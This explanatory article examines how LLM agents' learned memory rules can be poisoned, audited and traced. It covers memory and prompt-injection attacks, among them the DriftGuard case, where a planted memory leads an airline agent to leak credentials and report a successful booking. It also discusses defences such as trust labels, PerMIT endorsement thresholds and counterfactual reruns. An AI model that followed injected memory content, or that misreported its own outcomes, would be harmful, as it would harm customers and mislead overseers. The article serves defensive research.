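Many useful rules come from outside material, such as a courier's web page on how to claim for breakages. When Louck removed both ways of raising a label, attacks still failed, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured how often enforced labels make an agent involve the user, testing six current models in a simulated back office. With no attacker and no defence, the models completed between 89% and 100% of requests correctly without involving the user. With enforced labels, all six completed 86%. The figure was the same for each model because the test included 15 legitimate facts from outside documents, and each required one exchange with the user before the agent could act on it. Those 15 exchanges affected 14% of the 105 requests that depended on a stored fact. The software then stored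 the answer as the user's own statement, so the number of exchanges depends on how many outside facts an agent uses, not on how often it uses them.

That is a small drawback, but the simulated user always knew the right answer. A shop assistant can confirm a supplier's bank account with a phone call, but may not know whether a rule about the courier's claims procedure is right. Two independent parties won't vouch for the rule either, because the courier is the only authority on its own procedure. The rule would stay barred unless someone took the time to investigate.

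Labels also become useless if they are too coarse. Zhan and colleagues tried giving each note the least permissive label of any source in the conversation, whether or not the note drew on that source. Task success fell to 5.1%, compared with 53.9% with accurate labels. This is a problem for the suggestion to log everything in the model's prompt as a guard against incomplete source lists. If the refund agent's software computed labels from that log, it would label almost every rule untrusted, because almost every episode contains a customer message.

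As a compromise, Zhan and colleagues had a model pick the message that best supported each note, and had code assign the label according to who sent that message. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and task success stayed at about 40%. But the model still had to judge content to pick the message, and 0.6% of the labels were dangerously permissive.

### How PerMIT promotes entries

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) controls what the agent can read as well as what it can do. It treats text as trusted only if the user has typed or confirmed it. The main model receives an opaque reference in place of any other text, and a separate model without tools searches the hidden text. Before the agent can use any of it, a gate displays the exact text and its source, and a person or a verifier model accepts or rejects it. If they accept it, PerMIT creates a trusted copy and leaves the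 original untrusted.

This design guarantees that every argument reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or accepted by the user, word for word, for that tool. It also guarantees that the agent behaves identically in any two runs with the same typed inputs, random choices, displays and decisions, whatever the hidden text contains. The second guarantee covers rules like the one about fragile items, because the agent can't read a rule until someone has approved it. Jiang and colleagues checked the single-user proofs by computer, for runs of any length. The first guarantee assumes that whoever accepts a text means to authorize it, which a verifier model may get wrong. Approval is also looser than in Louck's scheme, because the agent can reuse it for the same text and tool at any later time and for any purpose.

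PerMIT counts each acceptance of a shared entry as an endorsement, with at most one per identity. An entry with enough endorsements is promoted, which makes it available to everyone without further confirmation. A valid rejection freezes promotion and sends the entry to a panel of later users who need it. In the live tests, promotion required ten endorsements. The panel had up to 31 members, and it took 20 votes to clear an entry or 12 to remove it.

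If promotion requires *N* endorsements, an attacker controls *f* identities, and each honest reviewer has at least a probability *q* of catching a bad entry, the chance that the entry passes without going to a panel is at most

(1 − *q*)^(*N* − *f*)

With *N* = 10, *f* = 3 and *q* = 0.5, this is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. The full bound adds the chance that a panel wrongly clears the entry. Jiang and colleagues' simulations confirm that this protection weakens when reviewers make the same mistakes. In their live tests, a single model family wrote and reviewed all the entries in each run, so shared blind spots seem likely. None of the 12 malicious entries they submitted was promoted, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

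The same tests give the most direct evidence of the drawbacks of such a filter when agents learn from experience. Communities of 90 agents built up knowledge about telecom support, and new agents then used it on unfamiliar tasks.

| Model | Score without shared knowledge | Score with unfiltered entries | Score with promoted entries | Entries, unfiltered / promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 88.2% | 79.9% | 71 / 48 |
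| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2% | 89.6% | 88.5% | 66 / 64 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | 100% | 96.9% | 70 / 45 |

Promoted entries helped, but unfiltered ones helped more with all three models. The two sets differ in content and length, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

Endorsements are also hard to combine with consolidation because each one covers an exact text. A merged or reworded rule needs new endorsements, so a store that rewrote its rules every night would rarely have any promoted entries.

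### Admission rules for the refund agent

The shop could apply these ideas when its software adds a rule to the store. Code would label the rule based on its recorded sources and treat any rule without a label as untrusted. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the source records, no unauthorized actions went through, but only 81.4% of confirmed actions did. OpenClaw instead lets the agent recall entries without sources. False records are more dangerous than missing ones. When confirmations were forged in 10% of cases, 8.8% of unauthorized actions succeeded.

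An untrusted rule could still help the agent search the catalogue or draft a reply. For any task that might end in a refund, the software would keep the rule out of the prompt until someone with authority over refunds had approved its exact wording. Software enforcement matters because models vary in how they treat a visible label. When Motwani displayed labels without enforcing them, attacks succeeded in at most 1% of cases with four of the models, but in 15% with GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% with Llama 4 Maverick.

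Consolidation should merge only rules with the same label. In Motwani's tests without this restriction, the software merged users' answers with untrusted notes on the same topic. The answers became untrusted and eventually expired, so the agents asked the users again. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 exchanges were about something the user had already supplied. In the shop, a manager's instruction about photos could lose its authority if the software merged it with a customer's version.

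The software should record sources even for rules that nobody has approved. When Motwani retracted malicious documents, none of the notes saved from them remained if the agent had recorded the source, but at least two thirds remained if it had not.

These rules would catch the customer's claim about fragile items, but they could easily let through G3, the rule about refunding cheap items without a return. A manager might approve G3 because it sounds sensible and saves postage. But G3 omits the closed warehouse, and it would be flawed for that reason even if every word in e6 had come from a trusted source.

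## Checking a rule against its evidence

A manager who sees only the text of G3 can't tell that it leaves out the closed warehouse. Someone has to compare the rule with its episodes, and they can use only what the shop has kept.

### An audit of one rule

An auditor, who may be a person or a model, can check a rule in five steps:

1. Open every episode in the rule's origin set.
2. Check that in each one the agent did what the rule recommends, and that this contributed to the outcome.
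3. List the circumstances that the source episodes share and the rule omits.
4. Search all other episodes, including failures, for cases that contradict the rule.
5. Find out who judged each outcome.

G3 passes step 2, since the agent did refund a cheap item without a return and the episode counted as a success. The fault shows up in step 3, because the log of e6 contains the message that the warehouse was closed. With only one source, though, any detail of the episode might be a missing condition, including the dent and the day of the week, so the auditor has to judge which details could have mattered. Having several sources narrows the list. G1 came from a plate, a coat and a lamp, so the type of item probably doesn't matter, but the damage was visible in all three cases. A photo wouldn't help with a radio that doesn't switch on, and G1 has no exception for that.

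For step 4, the auditor of G3 would look for cheap items that came up while the warehouse was open, and for any complaint from the refunds team. When a rule's advice backfires, the episode usually fails, so a shop that keeps only successful episodes will find few such cases.

Step 5 matters because judges differ widely. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three agents a store of past episodes and varied who decided which new ones to add. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

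| Episodes added to the store | Health-record questions | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those the known answers confirmed | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On the driving task, the agent did worse with the episodes a model had approved than with no new episodes. A better model would presumably judge better, but a model's judgment that an episode succeeded is clearly weaker evidence than a check against the right answer. In the refund example, e3 is supported only by a model's judgment, and e6 only by the customer being happy.

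### What each kind of loss prevents

The three kinds of loss described earlier (deleted evidence, unlinked evidence and links to too many episodes) block different parts of the audit.

| Step | Evidence deleted | Evidence stored but not linked | Rule linked to too many episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the sources | Impossible | Only by guessing from similarity | Possible, among many unrelated episodes |
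| 2. Compare each with the rule | Impossible | Only for likely sources | Possible, but a mismatch may just mean the episode isn't a source |
| 3. List omitted conditions | Impossible | Unreliable, as the likely sources may be the wrong ones | Unreliable, as unrelated episodes hide what the real sources share |
| 4. Search for contradictions | Only in newer episodes | Possible | Possible |
| 5. Find out who judged | Only if the rule's own record includes it | Only for likely sources | Possible, but not which verdicts count |

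Step 4 is the only one that doesn't need an origin set, so a company with years of unlinked transcripts can still discover that a rule is wrong, even if it can't learn why the agent adopted it. If the company has deleted the transcripts, it has to rely on newer episodes, which the rule may have shaped.

### Checks that models already make

Some systems have a model do part of the audit when it writes a lesson, while the trajectory is still in its prompt. The screening prompt in *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) lets a model accept up to five candidate lessons and requires it to reject any that the supplied trajectories don't support. In *RSIAgent* (2026), the agent reviews its whole memory before an update takes effect, with the latest trajectory and the verifier's evidence still available, and its instructions forbid it to record a failed attempt as a verified success. These checks are sensible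 but mostly cover step 2. G3 might well pass them, because e6 does give it some support.

*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes how GitHub's coding assistant stores each memory with citations to particular lines of code. Before an agent uses a memory, the software prompts it to open those lines and to store a corrected version if the code contradicts the memory. GitHub tested this by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, and reports that the agents consistently caught them.

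Those are probably the easiest errors to catch. One of GitHub's examples is a memory that the API version must match in three files. The three cited lines contain the same version number, which shows that the versions match but not that they have to. The method also suits code better than customer service, because the code can still be inspected. An auditor checking e6 has only the log, because nobody can now inspect the warehouse as it was that day.

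### IBM's pagination rule

The wrong rule about paging through search results, mentioned earlier, shows how a fault can persist through many derivations. Jayaram and colleagues quote the rule as "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned". This works if the agent knows the page limit, but in the task that went wrong, the agent assumed a limit of 20 when the API's default was 5.

Suppose a music app holds 12 songs and returns them in pages of 5, 5 and 2. An agent that stops at the first page with fewer songs than the page limit will retrieve all 12 if it uses the correct limit of 5. If it uses a limit of 20 instead, it stops after the first page with only 5 songs. It gets no error message, and the first page would look the same if the app held only 5 songs.

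The agent had passed this task without any rules, so the rule made its performance on the task worse. The team reworded the rule by hand to "pass an explicit page limit and loop until a page comes back empty". In the music example this takes one extra request, for the empty page, but the agent no longer has to guess. The agent passed the task again, and completion of hard tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%.

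The size of that rise is weak evidence for the new wording. The percentages fit 42 and then 46 tasks out of 63, and the team itself would count a difference of four as noise. Better evidence is that the team could explain the failure step by step, and that the task that had failed for this reason then succeeded.

An audit might have caught the fault at step 3, if the agent had known the page limit in every source episode and the rule didn't mention it. It might also have caught the fault at step 2. Of the 290 lessons that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote in these experiments, 62 came from failed episodes. A lesson from a failure is advice about what the agent should have done, so the episode doesn't show the advice working. If the pagination lessons came from failures, an auditor would have found several episodes with the problem and none that tested the solution. Step 5 would have found nothing wrong,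 because the benchmark's own evaluator had judged every outcome.

### Why recurrence is not correctness

Jayaram and colleagues had expected a rule to be safe if many episodes led to it independently. They now describe such support as evidence of "generality, not of correctness". Many tasks involve paged results, so many episodes produce a lesson about them, whether or not the lesson is right.

Repetition would be good evidence if the lessons' errors were independent. If each of five lessons had a 20% chance of omitting the page limit, the chance that all five omitted it would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But in altk-evolve one model writes all the lessons. If there is a 20% chance that this model always omits such details, the chance that all five lessons omit the page limit is still 20%, and the later lessons add no evidence beyond the first.

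Support is more useful for deciding which rules to audit first. It shows roughly how often a situation comes up, and so how much harm a wrong rule could do. Auditing the best-supported rules is more urgent in IBM's retrieval mode, which always includes them.

### How a rule produces its own support

Lessons also stop being independent once the agent starts following a rule, because it then learns from results that the rule influenced. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, including its mistakes. If the software then stores the new episode, two stored examples support the same mistake.

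Suppose the refund agent later handles two parcels that are a week late. The courier has confirmed that both are lost, so the agent sends replacements at once. A model then writes the rule "If a parcel is a week late, send a replacement immediately", which omits the courier's confirmation. With this rule in its prompt, the agent sends replacements for six more late parcels without asking the courier. The customers rate all six chats five stars, and each episode yields the same lesson.

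| Episodes | Rule in the prompt? | Courier had confirmed the loss? | Lessons added to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | No | Yes | 2 |
| Next six | Yes | Nobody asked | 6 |

The rule now has eight supporting episodes, but only two predate it. The other six show that the agent follows the rule and that customers like free replacements, but not that the parcels were lost. Some may have turned up the next day, after the chat had closed.

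A hurried audit could easily miss this. If someone opened three of the eight episodes at random, the chance of seeing only later ones would be 20 in 56, or about 36%. The auditor should therefore start with the oldest. Better still, the software could report a second number beside support:

independent support = the number of source episodes in which neither the rule nor an earlier version of it was in the prompt

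Here the number is two. The software can calculate this number only if it records which rules were in force during each episode, which is one of the fields suggested earlier for G3. Dates are a rough substitute, but they can mislead if the agent was already following an older wording of the same rule.

The six later episodes could have been real evidence if their outcomes could have counted against the rule, for instance if the warehouse had reported every parcel that eventually arrived. The shop could also leave the rule out of the prompt for a random tenth of late parcels and compare the costs. That would test the advice directly, though some replies would be slower.

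Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call the general process error reproduction. They split the risk into three probabilities: *q*, that the episodes a model reads when it writes a new rule include one shaped by a faulty rule; α, that the new rule is then faulty too; and η, that the system stores it. The chance that all three happen is

*q* × α × η

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, it is 18%. The formula separates the possible remedies but doesn't prove that errors multiply. A developer can exclude episodes shaped by suspect rules, which lowers *q*, or screen new rules before storing them, which lowers η.

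To look for the effect, the team logged which rules were in the prompt during each episode, which let them list the "parents" of every new rule. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged parent were more often flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. This fits the theory but is far from proof, because the agent may retrieve some families of rules on harder tasks, and without group sizes we can't tell how much of the gap is chance.

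Wang and colleagues propose storing only trajectories and outcomes, writing fresh guidance for each task, and discarding it afterwards. In their four comparisons, this beat storing the guidance by 3.3 to 28 points. However, auditors can't read the discarded guidance, even though it shaped a trajectory that stays in memory. A developer who adopts this design should at least copy the guidance to a log that the agent doesn't read.

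### Votes, recency and human review

Jayaram and colleagues now think the most important component their system lacks is a signal of correctness or recency, and they would not run an unattended memory loop without one. They cite ExpeL and Anthropic's Dreams as systems that have one, though neither system's signal measures correctness very directly.

| Signal | What it measures | Would it catch the pagination rule? |
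|---|---|---|
| ExpeL's votes | Relevance, and agreement with other rules | Unlikely, as the rule is relevant to many tasks |
| Newest entry wins | Which entry is more recent | No, as new episodes keep producing the same advice |
| Expiry | Time since the rule was last stored | Only until the agent learns it again |
| Success when used | How tasks went with the rule in the prompt | Perhaps, if it fails often enough |
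| Human review | Whether a reader finds the rule convincing | Only if the reader asks how the agent knows the limit |

Under the ExpeL prompt that Zhao and colleagues published, the model is supposed to upvote a rule that is "strongly relevant for the task", which a wrong rule can easily be. The criteria for downvotes compare a rule only with the rest of the list. The model has trajectories available when it votes and could notice that one of them conflicts with a rule. But each call allows at most one operation per rule, so a rule that starts with a count of two and gains five upvotes takes seven later calls to remove. Voting ends with training, so nothing lowers a rule's count if it fails in use after that.

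**Recency.** In Dreams, a newer value replaces an entry that it contradicts. This works for a customer's address, but a newer rule can be worse than the one it replaces. If a manager forbids refunds without returns in January and the agent learns G3 in February, the newer entry is the worse one. Expiry removes old entries whether or not anything contradicts them. According to GitHub (2026), *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview*, Copilot's memories expire after 28 days. This limits how long an error can last, but it also removes sound lessons about rare situations. Copilot's agents are also encouraged to store a memory again, with a new timestamp, whenever its citations hold up and it seems useful, so a plausible error with real citations could last well beyond 28 days.

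AutoRefine, which Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison, scores a skill by multiplying its success rate by log(1 + number of uses), so a skill with 60 successes in 100 uses scores twice as high as one with three successes in three. Every two rounds, it deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the skills that it has used at least three times. A skill's score counts every success that occurs while the skill is in the prompt, even if the agent ignored it. A bad skill also may not lower the success rate much. In another of the team's tests, an agent succeeded on 40% of 30 AppWorld tasks with correct skills, 23% with none and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The last two results differ by about one task.

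**Human review.** Developers can inspect a dream's output before using it, and Anthropic also lets them edit individual memories there. Of these signals, only human review can add knowledge from outside the agent's records, such as the shop's actual policy on returns. But a reviewer who sees only the text is in the same position as the manager who approves G3, so the review tool should show each new or changed rule beside its source episodes, oldest first. At five minutes per lesson, checking all 290 of DeepSeek-V3.2's lessons would take about 24 hours. A company could do that once, but not after every nightly consolidation, so it would have to review only some rules, perhaps those about money and those with high support but low independent support.

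A stronger model can do some of the reading. When GPT-5.5 screened each new skill before storage, the success rate in WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues added the screened skills to their own design, which normally stores none, the success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. These are single totals without error estimates, but they suggest that a rule can pass a screen and still not be worth following on every task.

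### How much research covers this

Ding and colleagues counted how many of their 435 works touch each stage in the life of stored information. A work can count towards several stages.

| Stage | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Validating | 87 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

Only 72 works (17%) deal with authority. The figure for validation overstates how many works check an entry before it takes effect, because most of them filter what the agent retrieves instead. Ding and colleagues call their counts scoping estimates, not a census. They also searched deliberately for work on governance, so the true shares may be lower. However, the share of works that touch auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

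The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, by a different group, covers fewer works in more detail. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no memory system that fully supports either handling conflicts between entries or verifying entries against evidence. The tools that came closest track information from outside the memory system, and what they record about an entry doesn't last beyond the current session. None of the 25 benchmark entries tests the whole chain from evidence to memory to action and recovery. The two memory benchmarks in the catalogue, LoCoMo and MemoryArena, test whether agents remember and use information, but not whether anyone could trace a memory to its source. Developers can therefore compare memory systems by how well they help agents finish tasks, but have no comparable score for how well the systems' rules would do in an audit.

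## Finding the rule behind a harmful action

An audit can show that a rule rests on weak evidence, but not that the rule caused a particular incident. Suppose the refund agent refunds a $60 coffee grinder without asking for it back, although the warehouse is open and the shop requires a return. An investigator finds G3, the rule about refunding cheap items without a return, in the agent's prompt. G3 seems the likely cause, but the agent might have skipped the return even without it.

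### Stored, retrieved, influential

Logs make it easy to confuse three facts about a rule:

| Fact | Where to find it | What it means for the grinder |
|---|---|---|
| The store contained the rule | The version of the rule store in use that day | The agent could have received G3 |
| The prompt contained the rule | The saved prompt, or a list of the rules in it | The model did receive G3 |
| The rule changed the action | A comparison with runs that lack the rule | The agent skips returns more often because of G3 |

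If the storage and retrieval records show that a rule never reached the prompt, the rule can't have influenced the model directly. The investigator still has to check for anything built on that rule, since skill S contains G3's advice and may have been in the prompt instead. Neither record can show that G3 changed the agent's action.

How relevant or suspicious a rule looks is also a poor guide to whether it caused the harm. Jayaram and colleagues found that tasks that improved with memory and tasks that got worse had almost the same average similarity to their retrieved rules (0.463 and 0.468 respectively, where 1 is identical). *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One is harmless but looks suspicious, partly because its wording is unusual. Another looks routine but supplies a payment address that an attacker controls.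 The agent uses the address, leaks the customer's credentials and reports a successful booking. Only neutralizing the routine-looking memory prevents the leak.

*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a method for attributing an agent's action to particular sentences in its context, including retrieved memories. The test set contains eight specially constructed trajectories, too few to show how often the method would find the right cause in practice.

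### Agents that carry rules without using them

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao and colleagues (a different group from ExpeL's developers) altered the contents of agents' memories and measured whether the agents' success rates changed. They used 13 models and nine environments, though not in every combination, and four frameworks:

- ExpeL gives the agent general rules and similar successful trajectories.
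- Dynamic Cheatsheet gives it notes and similar past answers.
- ReasoningBank gives it only condensed lessons.
- G-Memory gives a team of agents both insights and trajectories.

Besides removing each kind of experience completely, they made these changes:

| Change | To trajectories | To condensed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Delete the content but keep the line that introduces it | The same |
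| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | – |
| Corrupt | – | Replace some words with error tags |
| Irrelevant | Substitute trajectories from unrelated tasks | Substitute general remarks, such as that art expresses creativity |
| Filler | – | Replace the text with strings of symbols |

Changing the trajectories often sharply reduced task completion. With G-Memory and the model Qwen3-235B, agents completed 78.4% of the 134 ALFWorld household tasks. They completed 47.8%, or 41 fewer tasks, when irrelevant trajectories replaced the curated examples, but 77.6%, or one fewer task, when symbols replaced the condensed insights. GPT-5.2's completion rate fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the steps in the team's own past trajectories were out of order.

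Changing the rules usually had little effect on performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running ExpeL on HotpotQA, scored 53% with its original rules and between 47% and 56% with the altered ones. Larger models were no more sensitive to these changes. Across six Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, success rose with size, but the agents still depended much more on trajectories than on rules.

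On difficult science and engineering questions, however, agents were about equally sensitive to changes in trajectories and in rules. On two further sets of 100 questions, changing either made little difference. Using ExpeL with unaltered experience, Qwen3-32B answered 62% of one set and 48% of the other correctly. It scored 63–65% and 43–47% with altered trajectories, and 63–65% and 44–47% with altered rules.

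Removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered the agent's success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but replacing them with nonsense made little difference. The agent apparently benefited from having a block of advice in its prompt, largely regardless of its content.

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. One is that many condensed rules are vague or don't fit the task. In one example, an agent with lessons about searching typed "Anker chargers" into a shop's search box and, without submitting the search, concluded that the shop had none. Without the lessons, it submitted the search and found several.

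Another proposed cause is that models favour recent context. The team compared the influence of different parts of the prompt using gradients, which measure how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its input. Condensed rules had little influence in any layer of the network, trajectories had a moderate influence, and the current task dominated the later layers. The last proposed cause is that models can often do a task from what they learned in training, so stored experience makes little difference.

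This doesn't show that rules are harmless. The published example of corruption leaves most of the rule readable and marks the damage, so it doesn't test a fluent rule with bad advice, such as G3. Other experiments did find effects from such rules. Rewording IBM's pagination rule fixed the task it had broken, and removing one bad workflow in WebShop doubled GPT-5.4-mini's purchases. With only 100 HotpotQA questions, the six-point drop could also be chance or a real, moderate effect.

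Success rates can also hide changes in behaviour. If success is measured by customers' ratings, the refund agent would probably give away far more goods with G3 than without it but score about the same.

Even the verdicts in such studies need checking. In one published example, a customer asks about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent without lessons answered $365.42, for order 170, and the judge accepted this. But another example in the same paper dates order 170 to May 2023, so the answer can't be right.

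Still, the results are good evidence that an agent can have a rule in its prompt and act much as it would without the rule. So finding G3 in the prompt is a reason to test whether it caused the refund, but it doesn't prove that it did.

### Running the task with and without the rule

The test is to run the task many times with the rule and many times without it, and compare how often the harm occurs. For the coffee grinder, the investigator would:

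1. Restore the state just before the refund, including the conversation, the tool results, the other rules and the model version.
2. Replace the refund tool with a simulated one, so that no money moves.
3. Run the agent 40 times with G3 and 40 times without it.
4. Count the runs in which it refunds the customer without asking for the grinder back.

Suppose that 12 of the 40 runs with G3 are harmful, compared with 2 of the 40 without it. The difference is 30% − 5% = 25 percentage points, and an approximate 95% interval is

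0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 40) ≈ 0.25 ± 0.16

or roughly 9 to 41 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

This shows that G3 makes the harm more likely in this situation, but it doesn't prove that G3 caused the original refund. At the rate seen without G3, about 2 of the 12 harmful runs would have happened anyway, so the probability that G3 caused any one of them is about five in six.

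Pan and colleagues run a similar test on memories that an attacker may have planted. They restore the state recorded before an action and continue from there twice with the same settings and random seed, once with the original memory and once with a version that a language model has rewritten to remove the suspected instruction. They then check whether the next action changes, whether the attack or policy violation disappears, and whether the agent now completes its task.

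They repeat each comparison and take a majority vote on each of these outcomes. Voting suits an attack that works most of the time, but it would miss G3. The agent skips the return in only 30% of runs with G3, so most pairs have no harm for the other version to remove. An investigator should count how often the harm occurs instead of taking a vote.

Deleting G3 shortens the prompt as well as removing the advice, and the ReasoningBank results suggest that the mere presence of a block of text can affect an agent. A third set of runs, with a harmless rule of similar length in place of G3, would help separate the two effects.

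The comparison also has to use the same task. Jayaram and colleagues describe an agent in IBM's watsonx Orchestrate that submitted an expense claim twice because it had not converted the receipt to an accepted format. After it learned a rule about converting receipts, it handled another employee's claim with one submission, in 10 steps instead of 13. The rule probably helped, but the claims had different receipts, and the team doesn't treat the difference as a controlled measurement.

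Because this test is slow, some researchers look for faster substitutes. Testing each of *K* retrieved memories separately takes *K* extra sets of runs, so Pan and colleagues do it in advance and train a smaller model to predict the results while an agent is working. Such a prediction can identify a rule to test, but it isn't a test itself. *ConMem* (2026) describes a check on individual answers. A model answers a question with and without a memory, and a judge classifies the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. The judge does this separately from grading the answers, because answer quality can vary between runs even if the memory has no effect.

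### Why one rerun is misleading

One harmless run after deleting the suspicious rule is hardly evidence that the rule caused the problem. In the example above, if G3 is to blame, a run without it has a 95% chance of being harmless. If G3 has no effect and the agent skips the return 30% of the time regardless, that chance is still 70%. A harmless run is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if G3 is to blame.

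In IBM's measurements, about 32 of the 168 AppWorld tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse across identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2. The overall score barely moved because the changes cancelled out. Jayaram and colleagues had expected the runs to be comparable because they used a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, which are supposed to remove randomness.

That means about 16 tasks changed from failure to success with no change to the agent. In the team's experiments, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed between 18 and 34 tasks per run, depending on its rules. If the figure of 32 compares two runs, roughly half or more of the failures would have become successes on a second attempt. An investigator who deleted a rule before that attempt would have credited the deletion with the improvement.

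Small edits to a prompt can also change outcomes for no obvious reason. The team saw closely related tasks change in opposite directions after unrelated edits. Removing any rule is also a small edit, which is another reason to include runs that replace the rule with something harmless.

More runs reduce the uncertainty, but the number needed depends on how common the harm is. With 10 runs on each side instead of 40, the interval in the example would be twice as wide and would include zero. If the rates were ten times lower, at 3% and 0.5%, distinguishing the difference from chance would take more than 200 runs on each side. For rare and serious harms, a company may have to test a situation chosen to make the harm more likely, and the result may not carry over exactly to ordinary cases.

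### Rules that act together

Removing one rule at a time can give the wrong answer when two rules interact. Suppose the prompt contains G3 and a rule that items under $100 count as cheap. The agent may need both before it gives away a $60 grinder. Or suppose the prompt contains G3 and skill S, which has the same advice, so that either is enough. With invented rates of harm, the two cases look like this:

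| In the prompt | G3 and the rule about $100 | G3 and skill S |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Only G3 | 5% | 30% |
| Only the other item | 5% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

In the middle column, removing either G3 or the rule about $100 stops the extra harm. An investigator who removes only G3 may blame it alone. One who tests G3 in an otherwise empty prompt would rule it out, because it has no effect by itself. In the right-hand column, removing just G3 or just S changes nothing, so an investigator who removes them one at a time would rule out both.

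Running all four combinations of two suspect rules, with each rule either kept or removed, tells these cases apart. This is impractical for many rules, since ten rules have 1,024 combinations. A sensible compromise is to start with rules that give similar advice or share source episodes, and remove them as a group.

Another option is to keep half of the rules, see whether the harm continues, and then divide the responsible half again. For a prompt with 191 rules, this takes about eight rounds if a single rule causes the harm. If the harm needs two rules and they end up in different halves, neither half will reproduce it, but that still shows that the rules interact.

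Attackers can deliberately exploit interactions between memories. Pan and colleagues mention an attack called MemCollusion, which assembles a harmful instruction from memories that look innocent individually. Their test neutralizes one memory at a time. It should work if the attack needs every fragment, but could fail if the attacker has planted spare copies.

### Following an error through memory operations

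Once tests implicate a rule, the investigator still needs to know which step made it harmful. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) follows errors through the operations of a memory system. It adds tracing statements to the system's code that log every operation, such as a search, an update or a model call, with its inputs and outputs. The resulting graph shows how information moved from the original messages to the final answer.

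The method looks for the earliest decisive error. This is an operation that went wrong although everything leading up to it was correct, and whose correction would have saved the answer if every later operation had worked properly. The search has four steps:

1. Software uses the question and the correct answer to find the original messages most likely to contain the necessary information.
2. A model inspects the operations that used the earliest of these messages.
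3. If an operation preserved the information, the model follows its output to the next operation.
4. The model stops when it finds the decisive error or has taken 200 steps.

For G3, the trace might start from the message that the warehouse was closed. The next operation wrote a lesson that left the closure out, so the error lies in extraction, not in the later merge or retrieval. (Finding which of many episodes a rule came from is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

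To test the method, Deng and colleagues collected 1,514 wrong answers from four memory systems, and annotators identified the faulty operation in 160 of them. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

| Method | Found the faulty operation | Named the type of error | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log as plain text | 18.8% | 51.9% | 1.17 million |
| Follow the graph | 38.1% | 54.4% | 1.88 million |
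| Search the operations by keyword | 46.3% | 53.8% | 0.30 million |

The best method missed the faulty operation more than half the time, partly because the task is hard even for people. Pairs of annotators disagreed on between 3% and 46% of cases before discussing them.

The best method also depends on where errors occur. Following the graph worked slightly better than keyword search for Mem0 (59.2% against 55.0%), which often loses information while extracting or updating memories. In one case, Mem0 reduced a note about the user opening a car maintenance shop to one about opening "a shop". Plain-text reading found only 5% of Mem0's faulty operations, partly because the logs were so long that the software cut off their early parts. Keyword search worked much better than the graph for EverMemOS, where most errors occur during retrieval or in the final answer.

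An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. When a model rewrote only the Mem0 prompts used in operations that MemTrace had flagged as faulty, Mem0's score rose from 59.1% to 66.7% over three rounds. The score fell to 44.7% when the model was shown only the final answering step and rewrote all the prompts.

MemTrace is harder to apply to a harmful action because it needs the correct answer, which an investigator may not have, and because the tracing statements must be in place before the incident. For the grinder, the shop's returns policy could serve as the correct answer. The developers chose not to rerun the system, because correcting an early memory would mean rebuilding everything after it, sometimes across hundreds of interactions. The output is therefore a model's judgment about the records, and it makes sense to confirm it by running the task with a corrected rule.

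The current version looks for a single decisive error. Deng and colleagues describe a failure it doesn't cover, in which an answer needs information from several users' memories and more than one of those memories is wrong, so correcting just one wouldn't fix the answer. For such cases, they define the target as the smallest set of operations that would have to be corrected together, but they haven't yet built a search for it.

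### Replacing one stage at a time

Oracle substitution is an experimental way to find the faulty stage. An oracle, in this sense, is a stand-in that does one stage's work perfectly. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ask an agent the same questions under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| P1 | Whatever the agent's own memory system supplies |
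| P2 | The stored items that contain the answer or a competing answer |
| P3 | The original passages that contain the answer or a competing answer |

The differences in accuracy point to a stage:

- retrieval error = P2 − P1
- writing error = P3 − P2
- use error = 100% − P3

If accuracy were 60%, 75% and 95%, for example, retrieval would account for 15 points, writing for 20 and use for 5.

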